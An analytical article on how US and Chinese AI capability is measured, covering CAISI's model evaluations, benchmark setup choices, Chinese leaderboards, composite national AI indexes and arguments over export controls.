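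CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and its political superiors have used its findings to promote those models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". This is a good reason to check CAISI's work, but its reports also contain findings favorable to Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests, and it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

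A more technical objection concerns the choice of tests. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that the three tests with large gaps have a huge effect on V4 Pro's overall score, and that each has a peculiarity:

- CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive challenges and estimated the rest statistically.
- Outsiders can't run PortBench at all.
- CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

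CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not choose them by their results. That rules out the most obvious kind of manipulation, but an evaluator can still commit in advance to subjects in which it knows one side is weak. DeepSeek's selection is open to the same suspicion, and its paper doesn't mention committing to tests in advance.

The secrecy of PortBench is harder to fix. If CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, and the test would lose its main advantage. As long as it keeps them secret, nobody else can find a mistake in the tasks or the scoring. As a compromise, several organizations could each keep their own secret test, because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

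CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. It measured 90.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek had reported 90.1, so it evidently installed the model correctly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools, so this result does not show that CAISI gave the model a suitable working environment for programming or hacking, where the setup matters most.

The setup does affect scores on SWE-Bench Verified. V4 Pro scored 80.6 percent in DeepSeek's test but 73.6 percent in CAISI's, a drop of 7 points. Opus 4.6 dropped only about 2 points, from 80.8 percent in DeepSeek's table to 79 percent in CAISI's test. CAISI's conditions may therefore have suited the American model better, though part of the difference could be chance. A disadvantage of about 5 points would matter on SWE-Bench Verified, but it is far too small to explain the gap on PortBench unless the setup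 matters much more there.

Brand and Lambert instead cite Epoch AI's index, on which the gap has mostly stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1. That index can't settle the dispute for V4 Pro alone. One version of Epoch AI's data gives the model 149.7 points, with an uncertainty range from 146.9 to 156.9. This range includes both GPT-5, at 150, and GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.7, so the lag could be eight months or little more than four. Brand also thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

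### Settings that change a score

A model needs software around it to do more than answer questions. This software, the *scaffold*, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls when the run ends. CAISI used a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. ReAct comes with Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

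Brand and Lambert object to CAISI's use of the same scaffold for every model, arguing that developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code. They would let each model use the scaffold and prompts that suit it best. This would give a better idea of what customers can achieve, while CAISI's approach makes it easier to attribute a difference to the model itself. Richer scaffolds might not narrow the gap between the countries, since American models would benefit from them too.

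An evaluator also has to set a **budget**. CAISI measures it in *weighted tokens*, where a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts at 23 percent, and the total input counts at a further 2 percent. The total input is large because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. A model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones, and has a total input of 10 million uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allows for a task in SWE-Bench Verified. The limit for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond is one million.

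DeepSeek instead allowed up to 500 steps per task. If the model reread an average of 100,000 tokens at each step, a 500-step run would use a million weighted tokens on rereading alone, twice CAISI's limit. A model that solves tasks slowly would score better under DeepSeek's rules than under CAISI's.

**Reasoning effort** can matter even more. V4 Pro has one mode that answers directly and two that reason at length first. The scores below are DeepSeek's own.

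| Test | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

DeepSeek's headline figures and CAISI's results both use the maximum reasoning setting. A customer who turns reasoning off to save time or money gets a model that is much worse at math but only slightly worse at programming.

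CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence, and found that the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. With it, GLM-5.2 was only about 1 point behind GPT-5.5 on each of the three mathematics tests, so an evaluator who left out the prompt could have reported a gap several times as large. DeepSeek also wrote a prompt for V4 Pro that asks for a rigorous proof as well as an answer.

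CAISI also had to choose a numerical format for GLM-5.2. A 16-bit version exists, but CAISI used the one with 8-bit weights because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own customers. Using fewer bits can make a model less accurate, so CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition. This is reassuring for short questions but is weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where small errors have more time to accumulate.

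The **safeguards** need the most careful interpretation. For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the systems that normally block dangerous requests, though the models could still refuse as they were trained to. With those systems on, the hacking tests would partly have measured how often requests were refused. The results are a good measure of what American companies can build, but the public can't use the versions tested. In a separate CAISI test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. For an ordinary user with a hacking task, the difference between the American and Chinese models may therefore be much smaller than the scores suggest, or even reversed.

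A benchmark's name doesn't always identify the exact test. V4 Pro scored 67.9 percent on the original Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about 72 percent on a corrected subset. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but the joint British and American report two weeks later gave it 24.4 percent. The standard error of the July score was 0.9 points, so the 3-point difference probably comes from a change in the setup.

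### Cost comparisons

A lag in months also affects judgments about price, because people want to compare models of similar ability. CAISI looked for an American counterpart to V4 Pro by ruling out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

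The range is wide because each company charges separately for new input, repeated input and output.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the task. If a model reads a new 100,000-token document and writes a 5,000-token summary, V4 Pro costs about 19 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 10. If an agent reads the same amount of new text, rereads a total of 2 million tokens over many steps and writes 50,000, V4 Pro costs about 38 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 45. Real costs also depend on how many tokens each model needs for the same job, which is why CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks.

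CAISI's comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. It also leaves out PortBench, whose scoring didn't fit CAISI's method, and ARC-AGI-2, where the run with GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems.

The biggest limit of CAISI's price comparison is that it used only one American model, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. A reader who accepts DeepSeek's benchmark results would compare V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 instead. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *AI大模型周榜*, lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, about three and seven times V4 Pro's prices. The CFR fellow Michael Horowitz likewise wrote that V4 was at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. These figures are consistent with the smaller savings CAISI found, because they refer to more expensive American models. V4 Pro saves a lot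 of money on work that it does as well as Opus 4.6, but little or no money on work that GPT-5.4 mini can do.

Prices also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. By May 2026, the Chinese model was usually cheaper. A low price is of little use if the developer can't meet demand. McGuire noted that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. McGuire also noted that V4 Pro cost more than its Chinese rivals Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

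### Kimi K3's results

Kimi K3 did very well in general rankings. Axios reported that when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In the general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 while costing 40 percent less. It was only 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

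The model's Arena rating barely changed, but its rank fell. In early September it was twelfth with 1,489 points, 18 behind the leader. By November 22, according to IT之家, it had 1,488 points and was still the highest-rated Chinese model, but it had dropped to twenty-second, 39 points behind the leader. The American lead was therefore the same as in March.

The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI in July produced very different results. The institutes used ExploitBench, in which a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark includes 41 flaws, and a model earns partial credit for intermediate stages. The final stage is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. They also used "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers from UK AISI's study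 of open models. The percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Partial credit let Kimi K3 score 32 percent without a single full exploit. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

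UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The American models again ran without their system-level safeguards. The simulated network has a deliberately planted way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a complete attack shows only that a model can break into small, poorly defended systems.

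The scores of Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also vary a lot by subject. On Artificial Analysis's indexes for professional fields, the model scores 58 in strategy and operations, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In engineering it scores 50, which is 15 points behind.

### Chinese evaluators

Chinese evaluators do not always rank Chinese models first. One of the best known is OpenCompass, called 司南 in Chinese, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's OpenCompass Team (2026) says in *OpenCompass* that it is meant to fix the inconsistent criteria and fragmented data of existing tests. Its January 2026 ranking covered 26 Chinese and foreign models and put Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, according to 司南's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max were in the top ten, and some Chinese models beat GPT-5.2 on parts of the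 tool-use test.

To limit contamination, OpenCompass keeps its questions private and adds new ones from recent programming contests and from real users. It also runs every test four times to reduce the effect of chance. The Chinese models' good results on these questions are further evidence that their scores don't come mainly from memorized answers. However, mathematics and tool use each count for a quarter of the total, and language, reasoning, knowledge and code for an eighth each. OpenCompass gives no weight to hacking, which counted for a fifth of CAISI's May evaluation, so the two rankings would probably differ even if both organizations had tested the same models on the same day.

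OpenCompass tests commercial models through their paid online services and warns that unreliable connections and filters for sensitive words can leave some questions unanswered. CAISI avoids most of these problems with Chinese models by running their weights on its own servers.

Headlines about the best model often cite SuperCLUE, a series of tests in Chinese, but readers first need to check whether foreign models took part. 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026) reports that the July edition covered 12 models, all Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points and Kimi K3 second with 70.68. The March 2026 edition did include foreign models. 天天值得买's *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), a user-posted summary, puts ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro first among the Chinese entries with 71.53 points, 0.95 points behind GPT-5.4 in third place.

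In July, SuperCLUE also ranked DeepSeek's small V4 Flash above V4 Pro, 65.6 to 64.4. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro beats V4 Flash on every test at maximum effort. SuperCLUE's 1.2-point gap is small, but it shows that Chinese evaluators and developers can disagree about Chinese models, just as CAISI and DeepSeek do.

In November, SuperCLUE treated differences of up to one point as ties. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports a tie among Qwen4-Max (61.61), Kimi K3.1 Pro (61.46) and Tencent's Hy4 (61.01). Under the same rule, Doubao would have tied with GPT-5.4 in March.

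The rule is sensible but perhaps too strict. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69 percent in agentic programming, and an earlier Qwen model had timed out on 69.23 percent of the tasks. These figures equal 15/26 and 18/26, so the test seems to have only 26 tasks, or a multiple of 26. If there are 26 and the category still counts for a quarter of the total, as it did in July, solving one more task adds almost a full point to a model's overall score, so one lucky attempt could turn a tie into a lead.

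Time limits matter in this test as well. Qwen4-Max had no timeouts and scored 15 points higher than its predecessor, which timed out on 69 percent of the tasks. Speed may not explain the whole improvement, because the earlier model still solved about 42 percent of the tasks. Those two percentages add up to more than 100, so some tasks must have counted as solved despite timing out.

Scores from different editions of SuperCLUE's test aren't comparable. Qwen3.8-Max scored 71 in July, but a September version scored only about 43, according to 快科技's comparison with Qwen4-Max. The model is unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks, so SuperCLUE probably made the test harder.

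Language may explain some of the remaining disagreement between the countries' evaluators. DeepSeek's staff compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, and human judges who didn't know which model was which rated V4 Pro's work at least as good in 63 percent of cases. None of the nine tests in CAISI's May evaluation was designed to measure ability in Chinese. A company in Shanghai that needs reports in Chinese could reasonably give more weight to DeepSeek's small test than to CAISI's much larger set.

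Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as good behavior. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026), a University of Hong Kong study of 28 models that interpret images, praises Chinese models for safety and compliance in Chinese-language settings. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and treated this as censorship. The studies measured different things, but a model that follows Chinese content rules closely could gain points from one evaluator and lose them with another.

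However, Yu Xiaohui, the former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, gives an account of Chinese models' ability that is close to CAISI's. He told China Daily that they are broadly comparable with foreign models in basic capabilities and can be better at tasks in Chinese, but are weaker at more demanding reasoning and at using tools.

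## How national AI indexes are built

A composite index combines many indicators, such as patents, investment and supercomputers, into a single score for each country. Its results can differ greatly from a comparison of models. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, yet the same team's Global AI Vibrancy Tool gives the United States more than twice China's score, 78.60 to 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*. The two results are compatible because the tool mostly measures how much AI activity a country has, and the quality of the country's best model hardly affects the total.

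These scores come from a November 2025 release and use data through 2024. Stanford HAI plans to update the tool by the end of 2026.

### From indicators to a score

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe the method. They compare 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they group into eight pillars. (For the newer release, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, mention a "streamlined indicator set", so some of the details below may have changed.)

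The choice of indicators depends partly on what data exist. The team wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries.

**Missing data** are common even among the chosen indicators. If a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool gives it the median of the other countries' figures. China had data for 35 of the 42 indicators in 2023. Based on the coverage tables, the other seven were probably five indicators drawn from LinkedIn profiles, one drawn from job advertisements, and semiconductor exports, for which no country had 2023 data. The LinkedIn indicators carry about a tenth of the total weight. If China had the best value on all five and the United States the worst, the 30-point gap between their 2023 scores would shrink by at most 21 points.

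**Normalising** puts dollars, papers and megabits per second on a common scale. The tool gives the country with the lowest value 0 and the country with the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

A country's normalised score can therefore fall while its activity grows. In 2023, private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, which would give China a score of about 12. By 2025, Chinese investment had risen to $12.4 billion, but American investment had reached $285.9 billion, so China's score would be 4. Another common method converts values to ranks, which would give China a score of 97 because it is second of the 36 countries.

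Four senior members of the AI Index team each assigned weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. The team lowered some weights because the data were patchy, so a low weight doesn't always mean the team considered a subject unimportant.

| Pillar | Weight | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | papers, patents, models, open-source projects |
| Economy | 22.9% | investment, new companies, hiring, skills |
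| Infrastructure | 17.1% | supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | national strategy, laws, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | conference papers on the subject |
| Education | 5.7% | degree programs taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | social media posts |
| Diversity | 2.9% | gender balance among AI workers |

**Adding** takes two steps. The tool calculates a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, then a weighted average of the pillars. The Economy pillar makes up 22.9 percent of the final score, and private investment makes up 15.9 percent of that pillar, so private investment counts for 3.6 percent of the final score (0.159 × 22.9). Notable AI models count for 3.7 percent. Whether a country has a national AI strategy, scored yes or no, counts for 4.4 percent.

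The TOP500 counts for more than any of these. A country's total HPL speed on the list makes up 4.6 percent of its score, and its number of listed machines makes up another 4.2 percent. LineShine alone could therefore add up to 2 points to China's score, although it is poorly suited to training large language models, while the big American AI clusters that never entered the list add nothing.

The last choice is whether to use **totals or figures per head**. The United States led the 2023 totals with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. Luxembourg led per head with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Totals are better for judging which countries can build frontier models, because a training run needs the same chips and money whatever the country's population. Figures per head are better for judging how intensively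 a society works on AI.

### The Global AI Index

The British news company Tortoise Media started a rival ranking, the Global AI Index, which gives each country a single score. Security Informed reports that the 2024 edition covered 83 countries and combined measures of *scale*, a country's total AI capacity, with measures of *intensity*, its capacity relative to its population and economy. Fattorini and colleagues count 122 indicators in the index, nearly three times as many as in their own, and note that some, such as total public spending on research, are not specific to AI.

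Tortoise also set its weights differently, basing them on how comprehensive each source's data were, according to *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024). This avoids some arguments about which indicators matter most, but a well-documented indicator isn't necessarily important.

Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* still ranks the United States first and China second. Singapore comes third, helped by its intensity (AI activity relative to the country's size), but it was tenth in Stanford's 2023 ranking by totals. The method therefore greatly affects the rank of a small, rich country but not the order of the top two.

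The index also counts planned government spending, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*. China's March 2025 announcement of a $138 billion state venture fund could therefore raise the country's score before the fund spends anything.

Different indexes can have similar names. *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026), for example, comes from WITSA, a technology industry association, and covers 128 economies with 83 indicators. Some indexes don't compare the United States and China. The OECD (2026) launched an official index in February, but *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), which uses its scores for 38 countries, notes that China is not among them.

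### What the separate indicators count

The 2026 AI Index also publishes its indicators one by one, and the lead changes from row to row.

| Indicator | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment, billions | 2025 | $285.9 | $12.4 |
| Share of AI publications | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI publications | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
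| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 15,920 | 97,990 |
| Industrial robots installed | 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 |

Epoch AI's staff choose the *notable models* by hand, looking for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works, so a joint model can count twice. A model that leads the world counts the same as one that is notable for a narrower reason. The total also depends on how often companies release models. OpenAI alone had 19 in 2025, and Alibaba had 11.

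*Private investment* covers deals such as venture capital rounds in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few deals dominate the total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was more than three times the Chinese total for the year. Private investment leaves out what established companies spend from their own revenue. This is a serious omission in both countries because Google and Alibaba produced more notable models in 2025 than any other company except OpenAI.

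It also leaves out China's *government guidance funds*, which invest state money for both profit and policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding all of that to China's figure for 2025 alone would bring it to $196 billion, still well below the American figure. It is fairer to compare totals since 2013, which are $757 billion for the United States and $132 billion for China. If we add the guidance funds to China's total and add to the American total the $20.4 billion of federal contracts and grants that Stanford HAI reports for 2013–2024, the American lead falls from 5.7-fold to about 2.5-fold. This is rough, because some of the Chinese money predates 2013 and some may have gone into deals already counted as private. But leaving out the guidance funds clearly exaggerates the American lead, although the United States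 is still ahead when they are included.

For *publications*, Stanford HAI counts each English-language paper once for every country where at least one author works, so a joint American and Chinese paper counts for both. Leaving out papers in Chinese probably understates China's output. The database has no country for 39 percent of the papers, almost four times China's lead of 10.5 percentage points. These papers would change the order only if they were disproportionately American.

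The *100 most-cited papers* are a better sign of influence. The United States was narrowly ahead on this measure in 2024, after a much wider lead in 2021, when it had 64 papers to China's 33. Joint papers greatly affect the totals in such a small set. Each country involved gets credit, so the ten leading countries have 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. If at least six of those had no coauthor in mainland China, a combined Chinese total would be higher than the American one.

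China has a much larger lead in patents than in publications, with 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. (The Next Web gives 69.7 percent and describes these patents as filed, though an application may never lead to a grant.) Patent offices have different standards, and in a count, a minor improvement counts as much as a major invention. American patents have received 52 percent of later patents' citations to AI patents since 2010, and Chinese patents 30 percent. Citations are biased too, since inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and China's patents are newer on average and have had less time to be cited.

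*Industrial robots* are the weakest evidence about AI. The International Federation of Robotics counts reprogrammable machines that can move along at least three axes, so a welding arm that repeats the same motion counts even if it uses no AI. The figure covers new installations in one year and mostly reflects the size of a country's manufacturing sector. China installed almost nine times as many robots as the United States, but only about twice as many per person.

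### A worked example

The Vibrancy Tool also includes three of these indicators, which are enough to show how weights affect the results. The lowest values among the tool's countries are close enough to zero to ignore, so normalising only requires dividing each figure by the higher of the two.

| Indicator | United States, normalised | China, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 100 | 60 |
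| Private investment | 100 | 4 |
| Patents granted | 16 | 100 |

The Vibrancy Tool weights the three almost equally, at 35 for models, 34 for investment and 31 for patents when scaled to add up to 100. The American score is then 35 + 34 + 0.31 × 16, or 74, and China's is 53.

Another analyst might object that investment measures what a country spends, not what it achieves, and that the figure leaves out Chinese state money. It is also defensible to give investment a weight of 10 and models and patents 45 each. This reverses the order, with China at 72 and the United States at 62, and shifts the gap by 31 points using the same data. As long as models and patents have equal weights, China leads whenever investment gets less than about 19 percent.

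The choice of indicator can matter more than the weights. Replacing patents granted with patent citations in the same calculation gives China a patent score of 57 and the United States 100.

| Patents measured by | Weights for models, investment, patents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 35, 34, 31 | 74 | 53 |
| Grants | 45, 10, 45 | 62 | 72 |
| Citations | 35, 34, 31 | 100 | 40 |
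| Citations | 45, 10, 45 | 100 | 53 |

If the index uses citations, the United States leads on all three indicators, so no set of weights can put China ahead. Using per-capita figures has a similar effect. With patent grants and the 45, 10, 45 weights, the United States would lead by about 70 to 28, and South Korea would be at the top of the patent scale.

### Inputs, outputs and use

The analyst's objection to investment reflects a broader distinction between inputs, outputs and use. *Inputs* are what a country puts into AI, such as money, trained people and chips. *Outputs* are what its researchers and companies produce, such as models, papers and patents. *Use* covers adoption by people and businesses, and downloads of models. A country can do well on one and badly on another, so readers should check which one an index mainly measures.

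Based on the Vibrancy Tool's published weights, inputs make up about 46 percent of the score and outputs about 31 percent. Policy, public opinion and diversity account for about another 20 percent. Use accounts for only about 3 percent, measured by stars on GitHub, which programmers give to software projects they like.

The Global AI Index's Implementation pillar covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, so despite its name it mostly measures inputs rather than use. The Investment pillar also measures inputs, while the Innovation pillar counts outputs such as research papers and open-source work. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) nevertheless classes the Global AI Index as covering both the supply of AI and the demand for it, and the Vibrancy Tool as covering only supply.

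An index based on how many people use AI could produce a very different ranking. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th for the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3 percent, far behind Singapore at 61 percent. But such figures are hard to compare. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, which is difficult to reconcile with 28.3 percent being enough for 24th place. Stanford HAI probably combined surveys that define use differently.

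Downloads are also hard to assign to countries. Stanford HAI's data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cover only the 200 most popular models each week, which account for about half of all downloads, and a growing share belongs to users with no stated affiliation. The count also misses most of the leading American models, because they are closed and can't be downloaded. GitHub figures, by contrast, undercount Chinese work. American projects have about 30 million stars and Chinese ones 9 million, but many Chinese developers use domestic sites that the count leaves out.

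### The case for composites, and how well they are tested

The makers of these indexes know that weights are a matter of judgment. Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reproduces what appears to be an early description of Stanford's tool. That description called single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky" and left readers to choose their own settings. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* now includes a default ranking but still invites users to change the weights.

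Fattorini and colleagues argue that trackers of a single subject, such as investment or publications, are too narrow to show a country's overall progress, and that an index makes a large amount of data manageable. This argument is reasonable for a government that wants to find its weak points, since it can look at the score for each pillar, but less convincing when a newspaper prints only the total.

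An index maker can test a ranking by changing the weights, the normalisation or the treatment of missing data many times and reporting how often the order changes. Fattorini and colleagues describe such robustness checks as good practice and say they followed it, but they report no results in their paper. They suggest that a future version might let users test different ways of filling in missing data. They also warn that rankings depend heavily on the weights, and that only 9 points separated third place from tenth in 2023. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) gives equal weight to six subjects, including utilities and connectivity. It scores France at 88.8, the United States at 88.7 and Norway at 88.5, and warns readers not to treat these differences as meaningful.

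The American lead over China in Stanford's index is much harder to reverse by changing the weights. Besides the overall score, Fattorini and colleagues published three partial indexes for 2023. The United States beat China by 79.20 to 53.08 on innovation and by 59.27 to 27.09 on economic competitiveness, and it ranked first in the world on policy and public engagement. Reweighting these three therefore could not put China first. A user would have to change the weights inside them, for example by giving most of the weight to papers and patents.

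The same tool put China first in 2017, before the United States overtook it in 2018. But the data then covered only 52 percent of the indicators for China and 62 percent for the United States, so China's early lead is much less certain than the American lead in 2023.

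## From a ranking to a conclusion about policy

In April 2026, Chris McGuire wrote in CFR's assessment of DeepSeek V4 that an American lead of about seven months showed that US export controls were working. In June, China's state news agency wrote that LineShine's first place showed that the controls had failed. Both relied on sound measurements. But a ranking shows only where the two countries stand. To judge the controls, we also need an estimate of where the countries would stand without them.

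### LineShine as evidence of failure

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) argues that the sanctions became "a catalyst for innovation" because losing access to foreign chips they could rely on forced Chinese engineers to rethink the whole machine. James Lin, vice director of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's supercomputing center, made a related case at the Hamburg conference where TOP500 announced the result. He matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with Chinese institutions on the US Entity List. Lockwood, who was in the audience, agreed that Washington had in effect used the ranking as a "hitlist", and concluded that the bans had not worked.

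The controls were aimed at supercomputers as well as AI, so supporters who reply that AI was the real target are only partly right. American restrictions on Chinese supercomputing centers go back to 2015, and the official justification for the October 2022 rules, quoted in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), mentions China's exascale machines as well as its plans for AI. The policy failed if its aim was to keep China from building a world-leading supercomputer.

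The policy may still have delayed China or raised its costs, and a ranking can't show either. Chinese researchers were using an exascale machine by 2021, before the 2022 rules. With free access to American chips, they might have passed two exaflop/s years earlier. Or they might have bought Nvidia's chips and never paid for a processor like the LX2, in which case Xinhua is right that the restrictions were a catalyst. Even then, China could have spent the money it used to replace foreign chips on something else.

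### The missing GPUs as evidence of success

Harold drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same machine. He thinks the controls have so far stopped China from building a supercomputer for AI, though they did not stop it from building this one. TechRadar attributes the CPU-only design largely to American bans on GPU exports.

This argument works only if LineShine's designers wanted GPUs and couldn't get them. Japan could buy American GPUs and still built Fugaku without them. Chinese designers also had a domestic alternative, since the Chinese machine CNIS uses GPU-like accelerators. Lockwood's explanation is that someone in China thought a machine for physics simulation was worth hundreds of millions. One scientific machine is also too little evidence for Harold's claim about AI. By Epoch AI's measure, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has almost four times LineShine's AI capacity.

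Statements from Chinese developers are better evidence that the controls limit them. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said at the World Economic Forum that her company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, as Fortune (2026) reported. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about the constraint "all the time". But Chinese policy also contributes to the shortage. China blocks imports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to help its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

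### A lag of several months as evidence of success

McGuire argues that limits on China's computing power helped the United States gain its lead, and that closing the loopholes would extend the lead from months to years. The mechanism is plausible, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. But his conclusion depends on how long the lag would be without controls, which he doesn't estimate. If Chinese developers would otherwise trail by two months, the controls account for five months of the seven-month lag, but they account for none of it if Chinese developers would trail by seven months anyway because American companies started earlier and have more money.

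Chow reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, just after the first controls, and it has since shrunk to months. Chinese companies had stocks of older chips, and following a known method is easier than finding one, so the smaller lead doesn't show that the controls backfired.

McGuire's recommendation also hardly depends on the length of the lag. In April he wanted tighter controls because V4 was well behind. By July, Kimi K3 had come much closer on some rankings, and he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was not falling further behind. He again recommended cutting China off from American computing power. His case rests on how much Chinese developers depend on American technology, including chips and data, which scores don't measure.

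### A short lag as evidence of failure

The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* says that Kimi K3's release raised new doubts about whether the controls work. About a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". In 2023, the same firm had published an article by Patel and colleagues that called it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. The firm's two judgments are compatible because the 2023 article was largely about China's ability to make chips, and the 2026 comment was about training the very best models.

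DeepSeek set off the same debate in early 2025. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen found some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that strong models no longer need many advanced chips. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million came from multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2 per GPU-hour. It covered only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

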